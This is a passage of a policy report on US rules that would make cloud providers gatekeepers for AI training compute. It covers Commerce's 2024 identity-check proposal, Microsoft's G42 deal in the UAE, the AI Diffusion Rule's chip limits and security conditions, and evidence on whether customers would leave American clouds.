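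AI reporting divided them differently. The largest providers would have filed most of the reports, because they have the chips. Small hosting companies would rarely have had anything to report, but without a threshold they couldn't be sure, and the Coalition said its members lacked the staff to judge whether a customer's model met the definition. With a published computing threshold, nearly all of them would have known they had nothing to report, since a company with a few hundred ordinary servers can't host a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

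### What became of the rule

Akin Gump expected Commerce to issue a final rule with new duties for providers, perhaps narrower than those proposed. The rule was still a proposal in February 2025, when the Institute for Security and Technology published its report on abuse deterrence, and the AGORA database lists the rule as not enacted.

By then the AI half of the proposal had lost its legal basis, because President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The basic identity checks came from an order Trump issued in 2021, so the revocation did not cancel them.

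The associations had asked Commerce to separate AI reporting from identity checks so that it could improve the reports. The revocation instead removed the instruction to require the reports and left in place the order behind the identity checks. Those checks were the part of the proposal that small hosting companies had most wanted to stop, and the part least related to AI.

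## Microsoft's G42 investment as a test of the security role

In April 2024, two weeks before the deadline for comments on Commerce's proposal, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and both companies promised to protect American technology in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). No general law required Microsoft to take on these security duties, but the US government could influence the deal because exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE required a license.

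### G42 and its Chinese ties

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Alper and Bing (2024) report in *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI* that G42's owners include the ruling family, the state fund Mubadala and the American investment firm Silver Lake. G42's subsidiaries build datacenters, sell cloud services and run a national genetics project.

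In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. In his *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), he alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with companies that supported the Chinese military. He also cited G42's dealings with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and warned that G42's American partners, including Microsoft, were exposed to theft.

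G42 had already started to cut these ties. Xiao had told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2024). The company sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and removed Huawei equipment from its datacenters.

CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes a visit in late 2024 on which a group of American researchers looked into this. G42 told them it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though it admitted that much of it had already lost value with age. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched some of the removal. The sale of G42's Chinese stakes is less convincing, because Bloomberg reported that they went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both firms, so he kept his interest in Chinese technology.

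### The terms of the investment

Microsoft (2024) announced that it would receive a minority stake in G42 and that Brad Smith would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft would get much of its investment back in Azure fees. Microsoft would therefore be policing a large customer that it partly owned.

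The Biden administration largely orchestrated the deal to shut China out, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the deal did not authorize Microsoft to transfer AI models or chips to G42. Such transfers would come in a second phase and need Commerce's approval.

### What the companies promised

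The security promises are in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between Microsoft and G42. The US and UAE governments advised on it, and each company gives assurances to its own government. Nellis reported in *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* that the two governments had no direct agreement on transferring the technology.

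The companies did not publish the safeguards. In a November 2025 summary, Microsoft wrote that both companies must "meet or exceed U.S. standards" in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. It did not list the standards. Most of the known details come from interviews with executives and from documents that G42 showed to the visiting researchers.

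Microsoft agreed to guard its chips, its cloud services and, eventually, model weights. The main threat was China, acting through spies or companies posing as ordinary customers. Some terms also restricted G42 itself. G42 could not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, according to press reports that CSIS cites, and it needed Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.

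G42 would identify who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. G42 is in the best position to do this because it deals with those customers, but Microsoft has to trust checks made by a company that earns money from the customers it approves. The ban that Microsoft executives described to Nellis covers training, so it may leave Chinese firms free to run finished models.

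**Physical and network security.** Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) describes datacenters where Chinese nationals may not work and where G42 screens all staff, visitors and customers. The AI servers are on a separate network from the cameras and cooling equipment, so a hacker who gets into a camera can't reach the servers. G42 also watches for changes in computing use that might mean a customer is training a dangerously large model.

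G42's encryption makes some of this harder to police. G42 built software on top of Microsoft's confidential computing so that if an American court demanded a customer's data, Microsoft could hand over only an unreadable copy. This reassures Emirati customers, but it also prevents Microsoft from reading the data to check whether someone is breaking the ban on surveillance. Microsoft would have to rely on business records, as it did in its inquiry into the Israeli military.

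Microsoft accepted the security role before it knew how it would protect model weights, the most valuable asset in the datacenter. Smith admitted in May 2024 that the companies had not settled the method. Weights could not be encrypted while a model was using them, Nellis reported, and Smith thought that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft already sold confidential computing, but he evidently did not think it was ready for this use. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the datacenter with tighter limits on who could enter.

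Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It said it could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts, which is a serious threat to a company with international ambitions. But Microsoft would have to choose to penalize a company in which it owns shares, and a fine would not undo the theft of model weights.

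### Who could check

Microsoft could inspect G42's sites, but outsiders had much less information. G42 hired an auditor to confirm that it had removed Chinese equipment from its supply chain, according to a Bloomberg story republished by TechCentral. The fee was large enough that some American officials worried about a conflict of interest. Companies routinely pay their own auditors, so the payment alone proves little. The bigger problem is that Congress and the public had no published audit of G42 to read, unlike investors in a public company, who can read its audited accounts.

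Semafor reports that G42 also hired US Defense Department contractors to look for ways to break into its datacenters. This is a better test than a checklist, but G42 was again the client.

The visiting researchers toured a 21-megawatt datacenter that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found no evidence against the companies' claim that the datacenter's security matched normal American commercial standards, but they could not fully verify it. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the researchers but did not fund the research or have any input into the report.

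Their main doubt was whether commercial security, which mostly protects against criminals and privacy breaches, could stop a foreign intelligence service, as it was supposed to under this deal. A datacenter could pass an ordinary audit and still fail to keep one out. Bloomberg also reported that American officials were nervous about relying on Microsoft because of its own security failures, which a US government report had recently criticized.

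### Objections from Congress

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. In July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, to ask for an official intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before G42 received any technology, services or research (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They noted that the UAE's president had just been to Beijing, where he reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

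McCaul and Moolenaar accepted that Microsoft would restrict sensitive technology in the deal's first phase and wanted much stronger safeguards for the second. They did not ask Sullivan to cancel the deal. Moolenaar's committee wrote in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) that the deal "could be very positive for America", but it worried that American technology might reach China through a "backdoor".

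Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the government and that national security would remain "a principal priority". G42 did not respond to Alper and Bing. In May, G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi had told Nellis that the company had made a commercial decision to work with American companies and knew it would have to follow their rules and the US government's. Neither statement gave Congress evidence that the safeguards worked.

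The White House was more enthusiastic. Tarun Chhabra, its technology adviser, welcomed Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei. Asked how Washington would enforce such deals, he cited diplomacy and pressure from the American vendor, in this case Microsoft, which would want to stay on good terms with the US government.

Microsoft's most useful response was to change the deal. NBC DFW's *The Middle East Microsoft, OpenAI partner mired in national security controversy* cites a Politico report that Microsoft would lease AI products to G42 instead of transferring them. If Microsoft keeps the chips, G42 can't resell them or ship them to China. Leasing does much less to stop a Chinese customer from using the chips over the internet, so the customer checks still matter.

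### The chip licenses

In September 2024, Commerce approved a license for a datacenter that Microsoft would operate in the UAE. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports the conditions, citing unnamed sources. Microsoft had to keep out anyone on the Entity List and people from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The ban covered anyone who worked for an organization headquartered in China. Nobody could use the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

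Microsoft can apply these conditions because they depend on who the customer is rather than on what the model does. However, a Chinese developer could evade them by using a front company in a country that is not under embargo.

Earlier in 2024, Semafor had reported what appeared to be a separate approval for G42 itself to buy Nvidia chips, though it may have been the same license. The difference matters because Microsoft would have less control over chips that G42 owned.

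In November 2025 Microsoft announced how many chips both administrations had licensed. It measured them in A100s, an older Nvidia chip:

| Administration | Licensed chips, in A100 equivalents | Models of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | 21,500 | A100, H100 and H200 |
| Trump, approved September 2025 | 60,400 | GB300 |
| Total | 81,900 | |

An A100 has a little under a third of the peak speed of an H100, so if Microsoft counted by peak speed, the total is worth about 26,000 H100s. That is enough for serious training, although the chips may be spread over several sites. Microsoft and G42 executives told the visiting researchers they had in mind more than three times that capacity, in three datacenters with room for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, mainly to run finished models.

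Microsoft said the Trump administration's licenses came with "updated and stringent" safeguards but did not describe them. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that the licenses appeared to conflict with President Trump's remarks that the most advanced chips would not leave the United States. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the new chips had not yet shipped and that Smith said they would go into Microsoft's own datacenters.

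Microsoft expected to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. About $7.3 billion of this was for 2023 through 2025, including the G42 investment and more than $4.6 billion for datacenters. The other $7.9 billion was for 2026 through 2029, including more than $5.5 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure. This spending gives Microsoft strong reasons both to prevent a scandal, so that it keeps its licenses, and to avoid publicizing a breach.

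By then Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A datacenter has to hold a model's weights to run the model, so valuable weights were probably already in the country, in Microsoft's custody. In its account, Microsoft does not explain how it solved the problem that Smith described in 2024.

Both administrations' decisions show that officials were willing to accept the risk. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards worked, because the officials also wanted closer relations with the UAE and more business for American companies.

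### The four duties in the UAE

The UAE arrangement covers most of the conditions Microsoft suggested in 2023 for a datacenter license, but it does so through a contract and export licenses.

| Duty | In the UAE | Compared with Microsoft's 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Verify customers | G42 checks them, with particular attention to those who train frontier models | Similar, but the partner does the checking |
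| Report customers | G42's documents mention telling BIS about breaches of license conditions | Weaker: no known duty to report large training runs |
| Refuse customers | No training for Chinese firms or for people from embargoed countries | Stronger: the proposal did not list refusal |
| Hold a license | Export licenses for the chips | Similar security conditions, but for a different permit |

The missing reporting duty is surprising because G42 already monitors computing use for signs of large training runs. It could pass what it finds to Microsoft or BIS with little extra effort. Perhaps the unpublished terms require this.

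A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so G42's promise to give up Chinese suppliers does not bind the Emirati telephone company e&. As of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's datacenters. In February 2024, e& agreed to work with Huawei on energy use across its network, including its datacenters. A general law on AI datacenters could require every provider that wanted American chips to give up Chinese suppliers.

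### Could other providers do the same?

Microsoft got G42 to accept restrictions that American officials would have struggled to impose directly on a foreign company. Microsoft negotiated the restrictions and did some of the inspection, but much of its influence came from US export controls, which meant G42 could get the chips only with Washington's approval.

Few cloud providers could repeat Microsoft's arrangement with G42. A small AI cloud can't invest $1.5 billion in a customer or consult two governments about the contract. Microsoft president Brad Smith called the arrangement with the Commerce Department "informal" and said people knew "pretty clearly" whether Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo approved. An informal arrangement may work for one company whose president knows the secretary, but hundreds of providers would need written rules.

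G42 wanted such rules too. One of its executives told the visiting researchers that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors. The executive wanted the United States to set standard requirements for companies worldwide. The complaint is self-interested but believable, since a customer who dislikes G42's checks can look for a provider that never signed such an agreement.

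Microsoft's influence may also shrink as G42 grows. G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times the datacenter capacity provided for in its agreement with Microsoft, with other partners if necessary. Microsoft's penalties and site visits might not extend to datacenters G42 builds with someone else, in which case the US government would have to rely on the conditions it attached to the chips.

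## The AI Diffusion Rule and the cloud companies' objections

Microsoft's security terms with G42 bound only those two companies. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put similar terms on any cloud company that wanted large numbers of advanced American chips in most countries. The rule required an export license for these chips worldwide. It also let BIS vet a datacenter company once, as a "validated end user", after which the company would not have to apply for a license for each shipment.

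In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Federal Register, 2025), BIS said that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It expected large benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". To become a validated entity, a cloud company would have had to accept duties much like those Microsoft had suggested in 2023 for licensed datacenters.

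### Country groups and chip limits

Companies from the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could mostly receive chips in those countries without a license if they signed a certification. BIS would by default refuse licenses for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in between, which faced limits on their chip imports. These included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and the UAE.

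BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that can be added up across chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no license. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets that limit at 26.9 million TPP. That works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, the rating of one H100. The table converts the other limits at the same rate.

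| Route | Open to | Limit in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Buyers outside the embargoed countries | About 1,700 per buyer per year |
| Ordinary license | Buyers in the middle group of countries | About 50,000 per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to twice that if its government gave security assurances |
| National validated end user | Companies from outside the embargoed countries | About 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
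| Universal validated end user | Companies from the United States and the 18 allies | Shares of the company's own fleet |

Chips that went to a validated company did not count against the host country's limit, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. If other buyers had used up Poland's limit of 50,000, BIS would have refused further ordinary licenses there, but a validated hyperscaler could have kept installing chips. The country limits gave cloud companies a strong reason to seek validation and accept its conditions.

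### How a hyperscaler could divide its fleet

An American company with universal status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

A hyperscaler with chips equal to one million H100s must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It may put the other 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries. No more than 70,000 can go to any one of those countries, so the company would need at least four of them to reach 250,000. To use its full allowance, it could put 250,000 in Britain and Japan combined, 70,000 each in India, Brazil and Poland, and 40,000 in the UAE.

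Once the company has 70,000 chips in India, it can add one more there only if its whole fleet grows by about 14 chips. That would keep most of the fleet's growth in the United States and allied countries. It would also favor large companies. A specialist AI cloud with 20,000 chips could place only 1,400 in India under universal status, fewer than the 1,700 that a buyer could import in a year without a license. Such a firm would probably do better to apply for national status, which gave every company the same allowance regardless of fleet size.

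### The conditions of validated status

The company that owned the chips would apply for the status, and any other company that operated them would need it too. This requirement could have applied to the specialist clouds that run datacenters for hyperscalers, as well as to companies like G42.

BIS set out the conditions in 19 paragraphs, and the ones on security are the most detailed. A datacenter had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the government's security program for the cloud services it buys. An accredited outside assessor would confirm this every year, and BIS could see the result. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

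The company had to store the weights of controlled models on machines that held no other organization's data. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that reached the weights. If the limit was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only returns a model's answers. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so the narrow interface would be required above about 127 kilobytes a second, which is less than a chatbot with many users sends out.

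BIS also wanted to keep Chinese influence out of the datacenters. The company had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment and disclose most Chinese investments in it. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and people who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting. These restrictions were based on a person's past employers, whereas G42 had barred Chinese nationals altogether.

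The conditions on customers were much vaguer. A validated company had to carry out "end user due diligence" and keep records for five years, but BIS did not list the information the company should collect, although Commerce's 2024 proposal had included such a list. The company also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for Chinese military work or unlawful surveillance. A provider that cannot read its customers' data would struggle to guarantee this.

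Twice a year, each company would report how many advanced chips it had, of what type and in which facility. These reports would help BIS notice missing chips but would not show who was renting them. Companies seeking national status would also have to give BIS a list of current and potential customers with their application, and an updated list every six months. An Indian cloud company would therefore have had to give BIS its customer list, while an American hyperscaler with universal status would not.

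### Training a model on rented chips

BIS did not treat rentals as exports, but the Diffusion Rule still regulated rented chips, partly by controlling what customers could make with them. For the first time, BIS would require an export license for the weights of some AI models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the requirement covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold could rise over time, because the rule exempted any model trained with less computing than would be needed to match the best openly published model.

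A validated company needed BIS's permission to train such a model outside the United States and the 18 allies. It also needed permission to rent chips for that purpose to a customer headquartered outside those countries, even if the chips were in the United States. It could still rent out chips for running finished models, and it could adapt an existing controlled model if this took no more than 25 percent of the computing used in the original training.

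If training the Brazilian start-up's closed model on 60,000 H100s took slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, a hyperscaler with validated status would have to refuse the work until BIS approved it. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have reported the start-up and continued the work.

An American provider without validated status had a lighter duty. BIS added the situation to its "red flags", warning signs that exporters should look into, so the provider should ask whether the start-up meant to take the model out of the country. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the start-up that it needed one. A Brazilian company would presumably want its model in Brazil, and BIS would presume against granting the license.

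To receive chips without a license, a cloud company in an allied country such as Japan would also have to certify that it would not rent the chips to companies from outside the allied group for training controlled models.

The training condition covered only the largest models. A Chinese company could still rent chips to train a smaller model unless another restriction applied, such as the one on military use. Microsoft's 2024 license for the UAE was stricter because it barred training models of any size for Chinese customers.

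### How close it came to a license

Validated status had most features of the datacenter license that Microsoft proposed in 2023. A company applied to a government agency, met security standards, submitted to audits and could lose its status in one country or worldwide. BIS, rather than the company, would have decided whether to accept or refuse the largest training customers from outside the allied group.

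The status was still an export authorization. A provider with datacenters only in the United States did not need it, and an American developer could train any model there without telling BIS. A company that lost its status could keep running the chips it already had in the United States, but it might struggle to expand abroad. That threat would probably be enough to make a hyperscaler that sells in dozens of countries comply.

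### Oracle and the chipmakers

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, attacked the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), he rated it worse than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption that investigators could unlock. He predicted that the United States would give up most of the world's advanced AI projects to China and might lose its lead in cloud computing. He called the draft "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025). In *America Last* (2025), he wrote that the industry and those who want a harder line on China shared the goal of beating China in AI.

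Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, complained of "sweeping overreach" and of a rule "drafted in secret", according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration’s sweeping last-minute export controls* (2025). The complaint about secrecy is partly fair, because BIS issued an interim final rule and took public comments only after publishing it. But companies knew a good deal about the plan, since Glueck had evidently read a near-final draft, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

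In the *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule*, Finkle also objected that BIS would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. This is misleading. Some gaming chips are powerful enough to fall within the controls, but under an exception in the rule, Nvidia could have shipped chips not designed or marketed for datacenters to most of the world without a license.

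John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the rule would hurt American chipmakers and cede strategic ground, according to Fortune (2025). Chipmakers had an obvious interest in the country limits, and Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than at home. Glueck, Finkle and Neuffer all objected mainly to lost markets and the breadth of the controls. Those arguments are much stronger against limits on sales than against requirements for guards, background checks and audits. They depend on whether buyers could find good enough chips and cloud services elsewhere, including in China.

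### What Microsoft wanted to keep

Microsoft had lobbied against the rule alongside Nvidia and Oracle, but it wanted to keep parts of it. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Brad Smith asked the new administration to remove the numerical limits and stop placing friendly countries in what he called Tier Two, but to keep "the qualitative security standards and AI use restrictions". The piece was published on February 27, 2025, according to WorldECR's *Microsoft warns AI export controls threaten US leadership* (2025).

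Microsoft opposed the country limits but accepted the security conditions. It said the rule "rightly imposes strict requirements" on datacenter operators to keep chips from reaching China and to stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. It also wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources to approve companies faster and enforce the rule better.

Smith's main argument against the limits was that a customer in Poland or India might hesitate to build its business on Microsoft's cloud if it feared that Washington would cut off the supply of new chips. He had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, and he wrote that the country's leaders were asking why it was in the second tier.

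The Polish example doesn't show that the limits would have stopped Microsoft's investment. Even if Microsoft spent the whole $700 million on chips, it could buy only about 23,000 at an assumed $30,000 each. A hyperscaler with the million-chip fleet described above could have placed 70,000 in Poland. Microsoft also wrote that a solid majority of its computing power would stay in the United States, so the requirement to keep half there would have constrained it little.

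The UAE is a better example for Microsoft, whose plans with G42 called for more than the 70,000 H100s that the same fleet would have allowed. Customers may also plan beyond 2027, the last year for which BIS set country limits.

Microsoft could meet the conditions it accepted at lower cost than a small AI cloud could, because hyperscalers already run some datacenters to federal security standards for government customers. But its position also fits its 2023 plan, which never proposed limiting how many datacenters a country could have. Microsoft wanted BIS to drop the limits and still restrict advanced chips to certified datacenters, which would have brought the rule closer to the license Microsoft originally proposed.

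### The case for limits as well as security

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would protect against security risks without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Her statement doesn't explain why guards and audits would not be enough on their own.

Harithas (2025) offers a better reason in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Companies build datacenters where power is cheap, construction is easy and governments offer incentives. Those governments may not reliably share American priorities and may be hard to shield from Chinese influence. A secure datacenter can keep out thieves and dishonest customers, but the host government could still change its policy or seize the site, and the damage would depend on how many chips were there. The rule required companies to have procedures against seizure, but a company can't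 do much to stop a government from taking a datacenter on its own territory.

This is the strongest argument for the 7 percent limit, and Smith does not answer it in his post. But the argument doesn't justify the particular number, or putting Poland and Switzerland in the same group as countries with much closer ties to China.

Anthropic supported the framework, arguing in its submission to the government that American dominance in AI depended on keeping an advantage in computing power, which the rule could help preserve. It also proposed more action against chip smuggling and further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic rents much of its computing and doesn't sell chips, so it stood to lose less from export limits than Nvidia did, and it would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The industry was therefore divided, though Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google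 may not have shared its view.

### BIS decides not to enforce the rule

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet its main requirements for datacenter security and staff vetting. On May 13 the Commerce Department signaled that it would rescind the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements due to begin on May 15. BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule. The announcement suspended both the country limits Microsoft had opposed and the security conditions it had asked the administration to keep.

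## Would customers leave US clouds? The argument and the evidence

Opponents of Commerce's 2024 proposal and of the AI Diffusion Rule predicted that the rules would push customers from American cloud providers to foreign ones. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce in 2024 that identity checks would put people off many services or "drive them to non-U.S. providers". In January 2025 Oracle's Glueck wrote that Washington was "likely handing most of the global AI and GPU market to our Chinese competitors". GPUs are the chips used to train most AI models.

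The argument works only if four claims are true:

1. The rule burdens American providers but not their foreign competitors.
2. Customers dislike the burden enough to switch.
3. Foreign providers have enough suitable chips to take them.
4. The United States loses more from their departure than it gains in security.

### Lawful and malicious customers

When a lawful customer leaves, the American provider loses revenue and the United States may lose some influence over how the world builds and uses AI. The Coalition added that the customer might move to a provider that has weaker security or is closer to a foreign government.

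The worry about hackers leaving US clouds is that they will continue their attacks from places where American investigators cannot get the provider's records; the lost revenue hardly matters. The Coalition quoted the industry advisory panel NSTAC, which warned that attackers could move to "non-cooperative" providers abroad.

The Coalition also argued that attackers would use stolen identities to pass the checks. Attackers who can do that have no reason to leave US clouds, so they can't also be counted among the customers who would leave. The checks would mostly push out less skilled attackers, who would then lose the American internet addresses that attracted them.

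A developer who needs 60,000 advanced chips has far fewer alternatives than a hacker who needs one cheap server and can move in minutes. Restricted developers can still find some, as Chinese companies' growing use of datacenters in Southeast Asia shows.

Keeping a suspicious customer on American cloud servers is also less useful if providers don't have to report such customers. Investigators then get the records only after they know whom to ask about, as the Shenzhen University case showed.

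### Who carries the burden?

The 2024 proposal would have applied to American providers and, through them, to foreign resellers of their services. A French company renting out its own servers would not have had to run any new checks, so the first claim is correct for that proposal. But a customer could perhaps have avoided the checks by moving to an American provider's foreign subsidiary, in which case the American parent would have kept the revenue.

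The claim that customers would leave US clouds is much weaker for the AI Diffusion Rule. As Perkins Coie explains, BIS's license requirement applied worldwide and covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as shipments from the United States. An Indian cloud company that wanted a large number of Nvidia chips would have needed BIS's permission, just as an American company in India would. A customer could have avoided the rule only by renting chips outside BIS's control, probably Chinese ones.

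Allied governments could reduce diversion by adopting the same checks as the United States. If Britain, Japan and the European Union all required identity checks, a customer who left an American cloud would face them again at most other large providers. But such an agreement would probably take years to reach, and one country with plenty of chips and no checks could undo much of its effect.

### What a check costs

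Suppose a provider has 5,000 small customers who each pay $2,000 a year and one customer who pays the same total, $10 million, to train a model. The table uses Commerce's estimate of $39 per check and the $500 at the low end of the bank survey that the Coalition cited.

| | One small account | 5,000 small accounts | One training customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
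| Cost at $39 per check | $39 (2%) | $195,000 (2%) | $39 (0.0004%) |
| Cost at $500 per check | $500 (25%) | $2.5 million (25%) | $500 (0.005%) |

A $500 check would take most of the profit on a small account. Google Cloud kept about 36 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). At that margin, a customer who spends $2,000 a year brings in about $720 of profit, and a small hosting company may earn less. If each check cost $500, the provider would have to raise its prices or stop selling to foreigners who spend so little. A $39 check would take about 5 percent of the profit, which is unlikely to drive many customers away by itself.

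The cost of a check makes no difference to the customer training a model. Even $4,500, the highest figure in the bank survey, is less than 0.05 percent of $10 million.

A threshold would therefore address most of the cost argument. If only customers renting a thousand or more advanced chips had to prove their identity, the provider in this example would run one check instead of 5,001. The rule would not cover hackers who use cheap servers, but a government mainly concerned with AI training could accept that.

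### Why a large customer might still leave

Large customers have other reasons to avoid a gatekeeper. Under the 2024 proposal, the US government would have learned about a foreign developer's training run and past security incidents. The Coalition expected business customers to have an especially strong reason to switch because they would have to disclose their owners and keep that information current.

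Political risk could cost even more. Suppose the training customer sees a 1 percent chance that the US government will order the provider to cut it off near the end of the work, wasting all $10 million. Its expected loss is $100,000, or 200 times the cost of a $500 check. The customer could reasonably pay a foreign provider up to 1 percent more to avoid that risk, or up to 10 percent more if it thought the chance was 10 percent.

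These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why Microsoft's Brad Smith worried about customers in Poland and India who feared losing their supply of new chips. A threshold would only partly solve the problem. It exempts small customers, but the large customers it still covers have the most to lose from an American order, and losing one costs the provider as much revenue as losing 5,000 small accounts.

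### The forecasts of 2013

American cloud companies also feared losing foreign customers after documents leaked in June 2013 revealed PRISM, a program through which the National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies. Foreign customers learned that the US government might read what they stored on an American cloud, which is more intrusive than an identity check.

In August 2013, the think tank ITIF estimated that the American cloud industry could lose between $22 billion and $35 billion in revenue by 2016. The higher figure assumed that American providers would lose 20 percent of the foreign market. ITIF admitted that the damage was still unclear, according to Out-Law News' *US cloud providers set to lose billions following Prism revelations*.

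James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the loss could reach $180 billion, or a quarter of all IT service providers' revenue. In *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, he wrote that this depended on customers caring more about government spying than about the business benefits of the cloud.

Most customers evidently stayed with US clouds. By the mid-2010s, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google had well over half of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue, and the market was growing by more than 50 percent a year, according to Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%; Amazon Still Increases its Share* reported that the market was still growing by more than 40 percent a year in late 2017, and that the leading companies ranked in a similar order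 in every region except China.

Even with this growth, PRISM could have cost American companies a fifth of the foreign sales they would otherwise have made. The dollar forecasts are also hard to check, because ITIF counted a $130 billion industry much broader than cloud infrastructure. But domestic clouds did not move up the rankings in Europe or Latin America, as they should have if customers had left in large numbers.

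### Have customers left since?

More recent figures show no general move away from American providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61 percent of the world market in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to heise online's *Cloud Market* (2025). TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that a year later Amazon had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Their total had fallen back to 61 percent, in a market that had grown by 55 percent.

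Most of the companies known to have gained market share were also American. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle at 4 percent of the market, up one point, and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, at 3 percent. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, and Anthropic had 2 percent each. Together with the three largest companies, these American firms held about 72 percent. China's Alibaba had 4 percent.

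Worldwide totals can hide local losses. The German trade article *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) warns that most American suppliers of storage and infrastructure publish no reliable figures for Europe, and that the mainly American AI boom may mask a shift in Europe.

These figures also can't show how customers would react to a gatekeeper rule. Commerce never finalized its 2024 rule, BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the market figures end in September 2026, before new controls on remotely rented chips took effect. The figures show only that customers stayed despite general worries about privacy and American politics, so the claim that a particular check would make them leave is still a prediction.

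### Europe's own clouds

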